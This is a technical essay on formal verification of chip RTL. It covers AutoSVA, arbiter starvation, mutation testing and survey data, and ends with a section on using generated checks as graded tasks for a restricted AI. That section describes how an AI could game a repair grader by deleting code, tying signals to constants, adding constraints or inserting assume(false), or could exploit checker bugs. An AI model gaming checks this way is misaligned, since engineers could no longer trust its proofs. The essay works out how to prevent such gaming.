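The first line links requests to responses. The others define when a request is valid, when the module can accept it, when a response is valid, and which identification numbers must match. From these lines, AutoSVA generates two main properties:

```
load_set      |-> s_eventually(load_response)
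load_response |-> load_set || load_sampled > 0
```

Here, `load_set` is high when the module accepts a request, `load_response` is high when a response appears, and `load_sampled` counts the requests still waiting. All three refer to one identification number that the tool may choose, like the source number in OpenTitan's interrupt controller. The first property requires a response to every request. The second forbids a response when no request is waiting, so the module can't respond to the same request twice.

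The `s_eventually` operator sets no deadline, so a finite waveform can't violate the first property, because the answer might still arrive in the next cycle. The tool instead looks for a loop that the circuit can repeat forever without answering.

The circuit that acknowledges after three cycles instead of two satisfies both properties. A circuit with `ack` wired permanently to 1 fails the second, because it acknowledges even when there has been no request.

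A module may also have to wait for another. The load unit can't return data if the memory never responds, so AutoSVA turns the memory's side of the exchange into a constraint. When engineers later check the two modules together, they can convert such constraints into assertions.

### What AutoSVA found

Orenes-Vera and colleagues tested AutoSVA on seven modules from two open-source projects, the RISC-V processor Ariane and the multi-core design OpenPiton. AutoSVA generated 236 properties from 110 lines of annotations, and the team checked those properties with Cadence's JasperGold.

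| Project | Module | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane | Page table walker | All properties proved |
| Ariane | Translation buffer | All properties proved |
| Ariane | Memory management unit | New bug; all proved after correction |
| Ariane | Load-store unit | Known bug found |
| Ariane | Instruction cache | Known bug found |
| OpenPiton | Network buffer | New bug; all proved after correction |
| OpenPiton | Level 1.5 cache | Buffer properties proved; others failed |

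The memory management unit translates the addresses that programs use into physical addresses. When it received a misaligned address, it correctly returned an error at once, but it also began looking up the address. If the lookup failed too, the unit sent a second response to the same request. JasperGold found the bug in less than a second and produced a five-cycle waveform. Ariane's maintainers confirmed the bug and the correction.

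The new bug in OpenPiton was a deadlock. A team had reused a buffer that relied on the neighbouring module never sending more requests than the buffer could hold, but the new neighbouring module did. Three lines of annotations were enough to expose the problem.

According to the paper's conclusion, AutoSVA yielded proofs for all seven modules, but the paper's results include complete proofs for only four. The failures in the level 1.5 cache came from missing constraints on the messages it could receive. The team left those constraints for the cache's designer to add.

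The memory management unit also produced a false alarm. It looks up addresses for both data and instructions and gives data priority, so the tool found that a steady stream of data lookups could block an instruction lookup forever. The engineers knew that a single instruction can't cause that many data lookups, so they added a constraint to rule out that case.

Annotating the first two modules took 30 minutes, and the memory management unit took another 10. These times come from people with years of experience in formal verification, so a designer new to it would probably need longer, especially to recognise false alarms.

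### Progress proofs since AutoSVA

Later projects prove progress in ways that rely more on experts. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) presents a proof that a security-focused RISC-V processor behaves as its instruction set requires. The proof includes progress, assuming that memory responses and awaited interrupts arrive within a fixed number of cycles. It depends on intermediate statements about the processor's internal design, most of which can't be reused for another processor. *LASA* (2025) instead prompts a language model to write properties, including checks for deadlock and starvation.

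*NoC-Out* (2026) describes a library that generates on-chip networks, which carry packets of data between the blocks of a chip. Checking each router separately doesn't establish that packets get through the whole network, and proving a property of the whole network would be too hard for a conventional formal tool, even for a 2 × 2 grid of routers. So the library's developers used Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove progress for every network the library can generate. Designers who use the library don't have to write annotations or prove progress again, but specialists had to write the original proof, and it applies only to networks from this library.

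### What engineers still supply

Besides the RTL, each method needs some information from people:

| Method | Information from people |
|---|---|
| Symbolic QED | Valid instructions; how to split registers and memory; a matching starting state |
| A-QED | Input, output and handshake signals; valid inputs; maximum response time |
| A-QED with decomposition | Also, annotations that mark the parts and their data |
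| G-QED | List of operations; registers that may affect each result; interface protocol |
| Single-action check | Correct result of each operation |
| SEPE-SQED | Formula for each instruction |
| AutoSVA | Matching requests and responses; their signals; constraints against false alarms |

Much of this describes how to operate the design, and an engineer can often copy it from an instruction set manual or an interface description. Setting up G-QED took seven person-days for one of the two AI accelerators and two for the other, with help from the design engineers.

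G-QED's list of registers requires more judgement. The tool reports false alarms if the engineer leaves out a register that should affect the result, and it can miss a bug if the engineer includes one that shouldn't. Suppose an encryption circuit mistakenly mixes data left over from the previous message into the next one. The key should affect the result, but the leftover data should not. If the engineer lists the leftover data along with the key, the tool compares only runs in which that data is the same, so it misses the bug.

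Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that software could extract the list from the RTL to save work. As with other extracted specifications, someone who knows the circuit's purpose would have to review the list, because it would include the register with the leftover data.

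## Judging what a clean report shows

A manager approving a chip for manufacture may receive a report with thousands of passes and no failures. The value of those passes depends on how the team obtained them and how much of the design's intended behavior the properties cover. The tool's results and set-up files can show how the team obtained the passes, but the manager has to look elsewhere to judge how much the properties cover.

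### An order of inspection

The following order starts with what the tool reports and ends with questions that only the team can answer.

1. **Count the inconclusive results.** A summary that lists only failures leaves them out, and they can be the majority, as in Dehbashi and colleagues' X-propagation study. For every inconclusive result, compare the depth that the tool reached with the number of cycles the design needs to do its work.
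2. **Look for vacuous passes.** Some tools also have a "possibly vacuous" category, for properties that they have proved without yet finding a way to trigger them. A vacuous pass can be the only sign of a bug, for example when an undriven signal keeps the trigger from occurring.
3. **Read the constraints.** For each one, ask which block or program guarantees it and whether anyone has checked that guarantee. In unreachability reports, a constraint that is too tight can also make live code look dead.
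4. **List the black boxes.** Find the run that checked the inside of each one, because this run did not. In X-propagation reports, also ask whether the app assumed that the boxes never output an X.
5. **Read the waivers.** Recheck any whose reason lies outside the block, since the block may now have different neighbours.
6. **Compare the active rules with the vendor's full list.** Cypress had switched off both overflow rules, so its report could not contain an overflow error.
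7. **Check the versions of the RTL, connection table, register map and baseline design.** A table that is older than the RTL has no rows for new connections. If a tool extracted the table from the same RTL, the passes are no evidence that the wiring is correct.

### An arbiter that always prefers one block

A report can survive this inspection even though the design does the wrong thing. Suppose two blocks share a memory, and an arbiter decides which of them may use it in each cycle. According to the specification, if both are waiting, the arbiter must choose the one that has waited longer. The designer has instead written code that always prefers the first:

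```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)     enable <= 0;
  else if (wr) enable <= wdata;

assign rdata = enable;

always_comb begin
  gnt1 = 0;
  gnt2 = 0;
  if (enable) begin
    if (req1)      gnt1 = 1;
    else if (req2) gnt2 = 1;
  end
end
```

Software turns the arbiter on by writing 1 to `enable`. Each block keeps its request high until it receives a grant. The grant lasts one cycle, and the block may request again in the next.

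The automatic code checks find nothing wrong, but the code contains no arrays, arithmetic, case statements, shared wires or state machines, so most of the rules don't apply.

The unreachability app finds a witness for every line. To reach the last line, it turns the arbiter on, keeps `req1` low and raises `req2`. The app needs only one input sequence that produces a grant for the second block. It doesn't look for sequences in which the second block requests a grant and never receives one.

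The X-propagation app also passes the design. Its only flip-flop has a reset, so two copies that receive the same inputs always agree.

The connection table joins each grant to the right block, and the wiring matches the table. To prove the match, the connectivity app can treat the arbiter as a black box and let `gnt1` and `gnt2` take any values, which leaves the arbiter's faulty logic out of the proof.

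Finally, the register app proves all four of its properties for `enable`.

All five results are correct, and none depends on a waiver or a doubtful constraint. An equivalence check would expose the fault only if an older version had the right order.

### Starvation and order

The fault can make the second block wait for ever. A progress property catches this:

`enable && req2 |-> s_eventually(gnt2)`

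To avoid false alarms, an engineer needs one constraint that software leaves the arbiter on and another that the second block keeps its request high until it receives a grant. The tool then finds a loop in which both requests stay high, `gnt1` is high in every cycle and `gnt2` is never high.

The designer may object that the first block never makes two requests in a row. Adding this as a constraint, `gnt1 |=> !req1`, turns the failure into a proof, because the second block now waits at most one cycle. But the report shows a pass whether or not the first block really behaves this way, so if it sometimes makes two requests in a row, the constraint hides a serious bug.

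Suppose the designer responds to the failure by making the blocks take turns. When both request access, the new arbiter grants it to the block that did not receive the last grant, or to the first block if there has been no grant since reset. The progress property now holds without the extra constraint.

The order can still be wrong. If the second block asks in cycle 1, the first asks in cycle 3, and the arbiter comes on in cycle 5, the first block receives the grant although the second has waited two cycles longer. To catch this, the engineer has to keep a record of who asked first, for which one extra bit is enough:

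```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst || !req2 || gnt2)  older2 <= 0;
  else if (!req1 || gnt1)    older2 <= 1;

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  enable && older2 |-> gnt2);
```

The bit goes to 1 when the second block waits through a cycle in which the first block either makes no request or receives a grant. Any request from the first block in the next cycle must then be newer than the second block's. Both versions of the arbiter fail this property. The engineer also needs a matching property for the first block and one that forbids two grants at once, because an arbiter that always grants both requests would otherwise pass.

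### Oracle's RAPID chip

Taking turns is the correct behaviour in some designs. Narayan's *The future of formal model checking is NOW!* describes the verification of RAPID, a chip that Oracle Labs designed to process databases with less energy. One of its arbiters had to choose the requester that had gone longest without a grant, which means taking turns when there are two requesters.

Oracle's engineers proved that this arbiter never grants two requests at once, treats the requesters fairly and keeps waiting times within a limit. These properties don't determine the exact order of grants, so the engineers also wrote a small reference model and proved that the arbiter always makes the same choice as the model.

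The team had little experience of formal verification. It began with connectivity checks on signals such as interrupts, and then wrote its own properties for parts of the chip. These found 81 bugs in eight units:

| Unit | Assertions (approx.) | Bugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memory (SRAM) controller | 1,500 | 39 |
| Event counter | 1,500 | 15 |
| Memory parity error register | 150 | 8 |
| Memory access arbiter | 2,000 | 6 |
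| Interrupt controller | 3,000 | 5 |
| Fuse controller | 2 | 4 |
| Least-recently-used arbiter | 60 | 2 |
| Memory system interface | 100 | 2 |

The number of assertions is a poor guide to their value. In the fuse controller, two assertions found almost as many bugs as 3,000 did in the interrupt controller. The two assertions required read and write requests from the chip's self-test logic to finish within the expected number of cycles. The state machine mishandled back-to-back requests, and the failures appeared about 1,000 cycles after reset, so an inconclusive result at a depth of 100 cycles would not have ruled them out. After the designers fixed the bugs, the tool fully proved both assertions.

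Apps might have found some of the 81 bugs. Many of the team's properties check register reads and writes, as a register app does, but Narayan doesn't report how many bugs those properties found. Other properties check whether the interrupt controller interprets its inputs correctly or whether the memory controller calculates the right address. Those requirements come from each unit's specification.

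The team took several precautions that make its passes easier to trust. It checked almost all of its constraints as assertions in simulation, so a test that broke a constraint would reveal the violation. Designers reviewed the remaining constraints, which only made the proofs easier. The team also saved a reference result for every property. If a later run failed to prove a property proved earlier, the whole test failed, even without a counterexample.

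None of this established whether the team had written enough properties. Narayan calls the lack of a way to measure this the biggest unresolved challenge, and says the team relied on reviews instead. One designer also asked to see some simulations, which Narayan considered reasonable for the same reason.

There is some indirect evidence that the properties covered most of what mattered. When the team later simulated the whole chip, the only bugs they found in the units they had set out to verify by proof were in the memory controller, where they had deliberately left the bus interface to simulation. But they ran only a few of these simulations, so they could easily have missed a rare fault.

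### Measuring a property set by mutation

Mutation testing gives a more direct measure. It runs the checks on a mutant, a copy of the design with one small change. If the mutant behaves differently but still passes, the checks have a gap. For example, a mutant of the arbiter might swap the two grants, so that each block receives the other's. All five apps would still pass it, which shows, without any specification, that they don't test who receives a grant.

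ZipCPU applied the method to the register block described earlier, whose first proof covered only the bus protocol. The tool, MCY, made 1,000 mutants for each of three runs. An equivalence check compared each mutant with the original to avoid counting changes that have no effect.

| Checks | Detected | Missed | Not counted | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation | 627 | 352 | 21 | 64.0% |
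| Simulation and protocol properties | 777 | 204 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Simulation, protocol and register properties | 980 | 1 | 19 | 99.9% |

Coverage is the number of mutants detected divided by the number detected or missed, which was 777 out of 981 in the second run. This excludes some mutants, including seven in each run that a test or proof caught even though the equivalence check, which searched only 15 steps, had found no difference.

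The 79.2% overstates what the protocol properties achieved, because simulation had already caught most of those mutants. MCY ran the formal check only on mutants that simulation had missed. Of the 347 that had an effect, the protocol properties caught 143, or 41%. After ZipCPU's author added properties for the register values, the formal check caught 373 of 374. Each run used a new random set of mutants, so the comparison is approximate.

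The one undetected mutant returned its answer a clock cycle late. The bus protocol allows this, so whether it is a fault depends on the timing the rest of the chip requires. The new properties would also accept a wrong reset value, which the score doesn't reflect, because they copy each register's value after reset instead of comparing it with a specified value.

A mutation score measures how well the properties describe the existing design, including its mistakes. Suppose an engineer reads the faulty arbiter's code and writes two assertions:

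```
gnt1 == (enable && req1)
gnt2 == (enable && req2 && !req1)
```

These detect every change to the grant logic that has any effect, so they score 100% on it. They also require the arbiter to prefer the first block.

The opposite approach starts from the specification. Devarajegowda (2021), in *Model-based Generation of Assertions for Pre-silicon Verification*, requires a property for every item in the specification, with a label that links the two. The thesis also applies the "four-eyes principle", under which different engineers design and verify a circuit so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. If the arbiter's manager asked for a list of requirements and their properties, "grant the block that has waited longer" would have no matching property. Neither such a list nor a mutation score can reveal a requirement that the specification omits.

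### What the industry survey shows

The Wilson Research Group regularly surveys chip verification for Siemens. One of the survey's measures is first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. If it isn't, the company has to correct the design and pay for another version, called a respin.

In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. This group had 320 participants, according to the study's executive findings, so 5% is only about 16 people.

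Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) gives higher figures for earlier years, 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the two decades before. However, Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 the survey changed how it recruits participants, so results from before and after are hard to compare. This problem doesn't affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%.

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, but the 2026 survey found that firmware, power, clocking, safety and security problems also contribute. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail even when all of a block's formal properties pass, because the fault can lie in how separately verified parts interact.

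Devarajegowda cites the survey's 2018 results on the causes of functional errors. Design errors affected about 70% of projects, while specification changes and incorrect or incomplete specifications each affected about 50%. The figures overlap because a project can have errors with different causes. In 2022, design errors were still the leading cause.

Arturo Salz of Synopsys blames specifications more, saying in Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* that they accounted for more than 60% of respins. His figure includes cases where an engineer misread the specification. Devarajegowda counts those as design errors, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to.

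An app can miss both kinds of mistake, but none of the survey figures separates the flaws an app could have caught from those it could not.

The survey also tracks the use of automatic formal checks, which Siemens says include connectivity checking and deadlock detection. SemiWiki's *The state of IC and ASIC functional verification* reports that engineers used automatic checks on 32% of designs in 2022 and formal property checking on 35%. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, citing the 2024 survey, gives annual growth of about 8.7% for automatic checks and 5.8% for property checking.

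First-silicon success fell while the use of apps grew. Chips also became more complex, and the results might have been worse without the apps, so the decline doesn't show that they are ineffective. There is also no good evidence that apps prevent respins. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal and other advanced verification had fewer respins in 2024, but those teams may also have had more skilled engineers or more time.

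### Whether apps free experts for harder work

Vendors can argue that apps are still useful even though they miss faults like the arbiter's. If an app checks the wiring and the registers, the few engineers who can write good properties have more time for the arbiter. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* points to a shortage of such engineers, citing a forecast that demand for chip designers in North America will grow by 50% by 2030, while the rate at which new ones graduate will rise by only 1%.

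Siemens' *Do Formal Apps Help D&V Engineers Cross the Chasm* goes further and argues that apps also turn beginners into authors of properties. Its evidence is RAPID, where the team moved on to writing properties after its early success with apps. (It gives the number of bugs as 79, from a later article.)

Narayan's paper supports much of this. The first connectivity checks took a week, and their success led the team to try formal verification on individual units. With these checks and the proofs for the interrupt controller, the team didn't have to simulate every combination of interrupt source and destination. But the team also built a library of common property patterns, which an app doesn't provide. The library covered more than 99% of the team's assertions and let engineers write a short line of Python instead of learning SystemVerilog's property language.

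RAPID is also a success story that a vendor chose to publicise. Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, reports that companies use formal verification on 30% to 35% of designs but gain less from it than they could. That assessment comes from firms such as Axiomise, which have an interest in saying so because they sell help with formal verification.

The time that apps save improves the chip only if someone uses it to write the missing properties. At Oracle, the least-recently-used arbiter took one week, including the reference model.

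## Giving generated checks to a restricted AI as tasks

AIs, as well as engineers, could use generated properties. An AI could take a circuit and a property as its task and return a proof, an input sequence or new RTL, which a program would grade. This would suit a restricted AI, meaning one whose builders keep it from modelling humans.

### Where the proposal comes from

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for avoiding human models, mainly because they make an AI's work harder to audit. Suppose an AI designs a transit system, and people inspect the plan before they build it. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a plan that looks good but isn't. The inspection is then weak evidence, because it relies on the same human judgement that the AI has modelled. The paper compares such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the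 subject. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good.

They also argue that programming errors do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If a mistake reverses the sign of an AI's objective, it is better if that objective is about abstract puzzles than about human preferences. An AI without a good model of human psychology would also find it harder to hide its activity or manipulate its operators.

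Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive. One difficulty is that somebody has to turn useful work into "well-specified, human-independent tasks". Only people, or programs that also don't model humans, can do this.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a similar system called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes, to check that its computations involve nothing else. Hubinger warned that this may not be enough, because the system could build another model without the same limits.

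In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework in which an AI's output takes effect only after a formal verifier has approved it against a mathematical specification. One of their examples is an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add facts to a formal library. They expect this agent to learn little about the outside world, although its training would include the literature of mathematics and computer science. Computer scientists also write about users, attackers and AI systems, so restricting the training to that literature would limit the agent's knowledge less than it seems.

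Using formal apps as the source of tasks goes a step further. Kumar and Garrabrant's examples of human-independent tasks are theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose re-implementing faulty hardware, but their AI would infer the intended function from the old code and refine the specification with stakeholders, which requires some understanding of them. A formal app doesn't need that understanding, so it could do the conversion Kumar and Garrabrant ask for.

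Avoiding human models also has a drawback. To supervise how an AI reasons, and not only what it produces, developers have to give it feedback that reflects how people reason. Grading only the results avoids the need for such feedback, but developers lose a way to catch bad reasoning early.

### Five kinds of task

The apps described so far could supply at least five kinds of task. In the table, a trace is a counterexample, and an inductive invariant is a form of proof explained below.

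| Task | Input | Answer | Checker | Source of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle an inconclusive property | RTL, constraints, property | Trace or inductive invariant | Simulator or logic solver | Rule, table or older design behind the property |
| Reach a cover point | RTL, constraints, cover point | Input sequence | Simulator | Rule that code should be able to run |
| Repair a failed check | RTL, property, counterexample | Changed RTL | Formal tool | Source of the property, plus the old RTL |
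| Build a register block | Register map, bus description | New RTL | Register app and bus checks | Author of the map |
| Improve a circuit | Working RTL, measure such as power | Changed RTL | Equivalence checker and measuring program | Old RTL |

Traces and input sequences are the easiest answers to check. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes a hardware trace as a list of values for each time step, including starting values for any storage elements that the design doesn't initialise. A simulator can replay the trace, but the checker also has to confirm that the inputs obey the constraints in every cycle. Otherwise, the AI could reach a cover point by breaking the bus protocol. If no legal input can reach the point, the AI should return an invariant that proves it.

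Ordinary software can already build a standard register block from its map, so an AI would be more useful for unusual blocks. The four properties for the `clk_sel1` field are not enough to grade the AI's work. Suppose it builds a block that never completes a bus access and holds the field at 0. The reset value is right, the field never changes, and the read and write properties hold vacuously because no access completes. The grader also needs a property that requires every access to finish.

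When the AI has to improve a circuit, comparing its version with the old design prevents most such tricks. A grader should require a full proof of equivalence, and measure power on several workloads so that the AI can't tune the circuit to one of them.

An equivalence check covers only logical behaviour. A rewritten encryption circuit can match the old one in every cycle and still reveal its key through changes in power consumption. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

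### Checking an inductive invariant by hand

This counter runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0:

```
logic [2:0] count;

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) count <= 0;
  else     count <= (count == 5) ? 0 : count + 1;
```

Suppose the property to prove is `count != 7`. It is true, but plain induction can't prove it. The property holds when the count is 6 but fails at the next value, 7. Although the counter never reaches 6, the property alone doesn't rule that state out.

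An inductive invariant is a statement F about the circuit's state that holds after reset and that every step preserves. It proves the property P if P also holds wherever F does. With I for the states after reset and T for a legal step, the three checks are

I(s) ⇒ F(s)

F(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ F(s′)

F(s) ⇒ P(s)

For this counter, "the count is at most 5" passes all three. The count is 0 after reset. A count from 0 to 4 leads to one from 1 to 5, and a count of 5 leads to 0. No number up to 5 equals 7, so the property holds for ever. Other candidates fail at least one check:

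| Candidate | Holds after reset | Every step preserves it | Excludes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most 6 | Yes | No, 6 leads to 7 | Yes |
| At most 3 | Yes | No, 3 leads to 4 | Yes |
| From 1 to 5 | No | No, 5 leads to 0 | Yes |
| Any value | Yes | Yes | No |

Each check covers at most one step ahead, so the checks would be just as short for a 32-bit counter. The checker also doesn't need any information about how the AI found the invariant.

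Finding one can be much harder than checking it. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example with two variables, *x* and *y*, that both start at 1. Each step replaces both with *x* + *y*, and the property is *y* ≥ 1. A step from *x* = −1 and *y* = 1 would break the property, so the proof has to exclude negative values of *x*. But *x* ≥ 0 isn't inductive by itself, because a negative *y* could break it. The two statements are inductive only together. IC3, Bradley's algorithm, looks for states like the count of 6 above and tries to find statements that exclude them.

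Research tools already exchange proofs in this form. In the Hardware Model Checking Competition, tools try to prove or refute properties of circuits, and since 2024 the track for gate-level circuits has required evidence for every answer. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. A tool supplies a trace for a violation and a *witness circuit* for a proof. The witness circuit is a second circuit whose property is an inductive invariant. The checker runs five queries on a logic solver. Two check that the invariant is inductive, and three check that safety of the witness circuit implies safety of the original. The format includes the constraints, so the proof holds only under them.

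Checking the evidence added 34% to the total running time of the winning tool, rIC3, over the 248 circuits it solved. Across all tools, a typical witness circuit was 1.74 times the size of the original. Six certificates took especially long to check, but for five of those circuits another tool supplied one that took less than 100 seconds to check. A grader could therefore set a time limit for checking without excluding many solvable tasks.

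### A repair with three empty solutions

The faulty version of the 47-element array, which compares the index with 47 instead of 46, provides a complete repair task:

```
logic [7:0] mem [0:46];
logic [5:0] idx;

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)       idx <= 0;
  else if (step) idx <= (idx == 47) ? 0 : idx + 1;

assign data = mem[idx];
```

The AI receives this code, the failed property `idx < 47` and the app's counterexample, and has to change the RTL so that the property holds. The correct fix is to replace 47 with 46 in the comparison.

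If the grader looks only for a clean report, the AI can get one without repairing anything:

- **Delete the code that produced the property.** If the AI removes the array and writes `assign data = 0;`, the app finds no array to check and generates no property.
- **Tie a signal to a constant.** If the index is always 0, the app proves that it stays below 47, but the block returns the same element for ever.
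- **Add a constraint.** With `assume property (@(posedge clk) !(step && idx == 46));`, the tool ignores the step that takes the index out of range. The property passes, but the fault is still there.

AI systems do find such solutions. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a model that learned to satisfy a software verifier by inserting `assume(false)`, a contradiction from which any property follows.

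### What has to stay fixed

Philipp freezes the specification after people have reviewed it. The software environment then blocks the AI agents working on the task from changing it, rather than relying on instructions not to. A separate agent then reruns every check from a clean state. Philipp tested this on software and proof checkers, but the same rules fit RTL.

In the array task, the grader has to freeze the property, the declaration of `mem`, the block's ports, the reset and all constraints, waivers and black boxes. It must check the stored property on the repaired design instead of using the app to generate a new list. The AI then can't add constraints or get rid of the property by deleting the array.

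An index tied to 0 still passes. To exclude it, the grader can require the repair to behave like the original until the original goes wrong. It gives both versions the same inputs and the same array contents, and checks this assertion:

```
assign good = !failed && (orig.idx < 47);

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)        failed <= 0;
  else if (!good) failed <= 1;

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
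  good |-> fixed.data == orig.data);
```

The signal `good` is high until the original index first leaves the array. A repair that ties the index to 0 now fails after one step, because the original returns element 1 and the repair returns element 0. A repair that fixes the output at 0 fails whenever the array contains a nonzero value.

Some doubtful repairs still pass. An index that stops at 46, or that jumps from 46 to 5, never leaves the array and matches the original for as long as the comparison lasts. The faulty line suggests that the designer wanted a return to 0, so the grader could prefer the smallest edit, but that would only be a guess. An engineer can settle the question with one more property:

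`step && idx == 46 |=> idx == 0`

Freezing the declaration of `mem` also assumes that the declared size is correct. If the array should have had 48 elements, the index was right and the task has no correct answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. An equivalence checker can already do this for two candidate repairs. If one repair returns to 0 and the other stops at 46, the checker produces a waveform in which they diverge after 47 steps, and an engineer can pick the right repair. But if the developers train the AI on many such choices, it will start to learn what engineers prefer, which the developers wanted to avoid.

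### The human work that remains

People still have to do several kinds of work before or after the AI does its part:

| Work | How often | Tasks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for automatic checks | Once per rule | Inconclusive properties, cover points, repairs |
| Connection table | Once per chip or block, with updates | Inconclusive properties, repairs |
| Register map | Once per block, with updates | Register blocks, inconclusive properties, repairs |
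| Bus mapping | Once per block | Register blocks |
| Constraints | Once per block, and after false alarms | All five |
| Waivers | For each finding or group of findings | Repairs |
| Choice between acceptable repairs | For each unclear repair | Repairs |

Vendors have already written the rules, and a project needs its register map anyway. The connection table and the bus mapping each took Cypress a few days at most. This is a modest amount of work if each source produces hundreds of tasks.

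Constraints need more care, because each one is an assumption about what a neighbouring block or a program will do. The AI can't be allowed to write them unsupervised, because it could exclude the cases where its own work fails. If the engineers leave out a constraint, the AI may work on a violation that can't happen in the real chip. The AI may also prove a property that fails in use if they make a constraint too strong.

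The largest obstacle to setting repair tasks automatically is that somebody must first sort the findings into faults and waivers. Most of AutoCheck's 11,017 findings at Cypress were flip-flops with unresolved initial values, probably caused by the set-up rather than the design. An AI given each of these as a repair task might add thousands of resets to a working block, making the circuit larger without correcting a fault.

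Inconclusive properties and cover points don't need this sorting, because a correct trace or invariant is true of the circuit under the given constraints even if nobody finds it useful. Once the constraints exist, a company could generate thousands of these tasks, and engineers would need to look only at the answers that might affect the design.

### What existing engines leave unsolved

Formal tools already settle most connectivity properties and many others without AI. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gives some idea of what remains. The organisers collected 20,532 word-level problems, which keep numbers and memories whole instead of splitting them into bits. They removed 5,412 that every entrant could solve within ten seconds and chose 640 of the rest. They also translated 330 of these into gates and added 264 older gate-level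 problems about progress. Each tool had one hour per problem on a 16-core machine.

The tools left 171 of the 640 word-level problems (27%) and 86 of the 594 gate-level problems (14%) unsolved. These shares don't carry over to a chip project, because the organisers deliberately removed the easy problems, and some of the unsolved ones may only need more time. But the unsolved problems, and the tens of thousands of cover points that the app left undecided at Cypress, show that well-defined tasks remain.

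An AI would compete most directly with these engines when it looks for traces and invariants. It could also help them by suggesting invariants that an engine can use to finish a proof itself. Ordinary formal tools check candidate repairs and power-saving changes but don't write them.

### Traces of people in the code

RTL contains information about the people who wrote it. A comment may mention a customer's deadline, and a signal's name may reveal that an engineer added the signal for a demonstration. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

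A program can delete the comments and replace the names with numbers. The competition's gate-level format goes further and describes the circuit's logic with only inputs, storage elements, AND gates and inverters. This also removes useful information, such as the names `full` and `empty`, which suggest that the two signals should never be high together. Some information about people survives in the circuit itself, such as the shapes of letters in a display controller.

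A language model trained on human writing has already learned about people, and renaming the signals in its tasks won't change that. To keep the restriction, developers would have to train a system on circuits and checker results alone, without the general knowledge that makes language models so capable. Kumar and Garrabrant list this possible loss of performance as a difficulty.

They also suggest that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In chip design, randomly generated circuits could serve as that environment, since a formal tool can grade answers about them without human labels. An AI trained only on random circuits might still do poorly on real ones, which have far more regular structure.

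### Errors in the checker

An engineer usually finds a bug in a proof checker only by accident. An AI whose reward depends on passing the check has a reason to find such bugs, as Philipp points out, and training would reinforce any answer that exploits them.

Philipp found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base 8. As a result, it accepted a proof that a formula had no solution when the formula did have one. When a solver searches for a violation of a property, "no solution" means that the property holds, so the same kind of error could certify a faulty circuit. Circuit-proving tools also make mistakes. HWMCC (2024), the competition's results page for that year, reports that SuperCAR gave inconsistent answers. In 2025, the organisers rejected 9 of 992 gate-level proofs and 23 of 833 gate-level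 traces as incorrect.

The organisers could reject these answers because separate programs checked the evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which may be just a few hundred lines long. Philipp's experience suggests that people have to trust more than that. Philipp's system has two separately written checkers for most proof formats, each proved correct, but it still relies on the core of a proof assistant, several compilers, the programs that read input files, and the specifications.

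A correct proof can also be about the wrong problem. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored some commands in its input and then produced a valid proof about a different problem. In chip design, a proof could similarly be about gates that don't match the RTL. The grader should therefore do its own translation of the RTL and never accept a circuit model that the AI supplies.

Giving generated checks to a restricted AI as tasks doesn't help if the property being checked is wrong. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions for an accepted proof to guarantee that a system is safe, including a sound verifier and definitions that match what people mean by safety. Better checkers can satisfy only the verifier condition.

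### Work that no structure specifies

The apps generate checks from sources such as array declarations, connection tables and register maps, so they miss requirements that appear in none of these, such as the requirement that an arbiter grant the block that has waited longer. An AI trained only on generated tasks would never have to meet that requirement, although an engineer may care about it more than about any property the apps check. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the same problem on a larger scale when they ask how a system that excels at theorem proving would lead to a better future.

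Some valuable work needs no new requirement. If the task is to design a circuit that does the same job as an old one with less power, the old circuit already defines the job. For other work, people can write a few important properties by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro expect large gains from requirements that are easy to specify, for example in cybersecurity. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A security team could write such a property once and set it as a task for many designs, but writing it takes the skilled people that generated properties were supposed to replace.

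Hubinger also objected that an AI which can't reason about people can advance technology but can't help make other AI systems safe. This objection is especially strong for chips, because faster and cheaper ones make it easier for anyone to train a powerful AI without restrictions. Developers could reduce this effect by drawing the tasks from security hardware instead of AI accelerators.

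## What current AI systems do with formal tools

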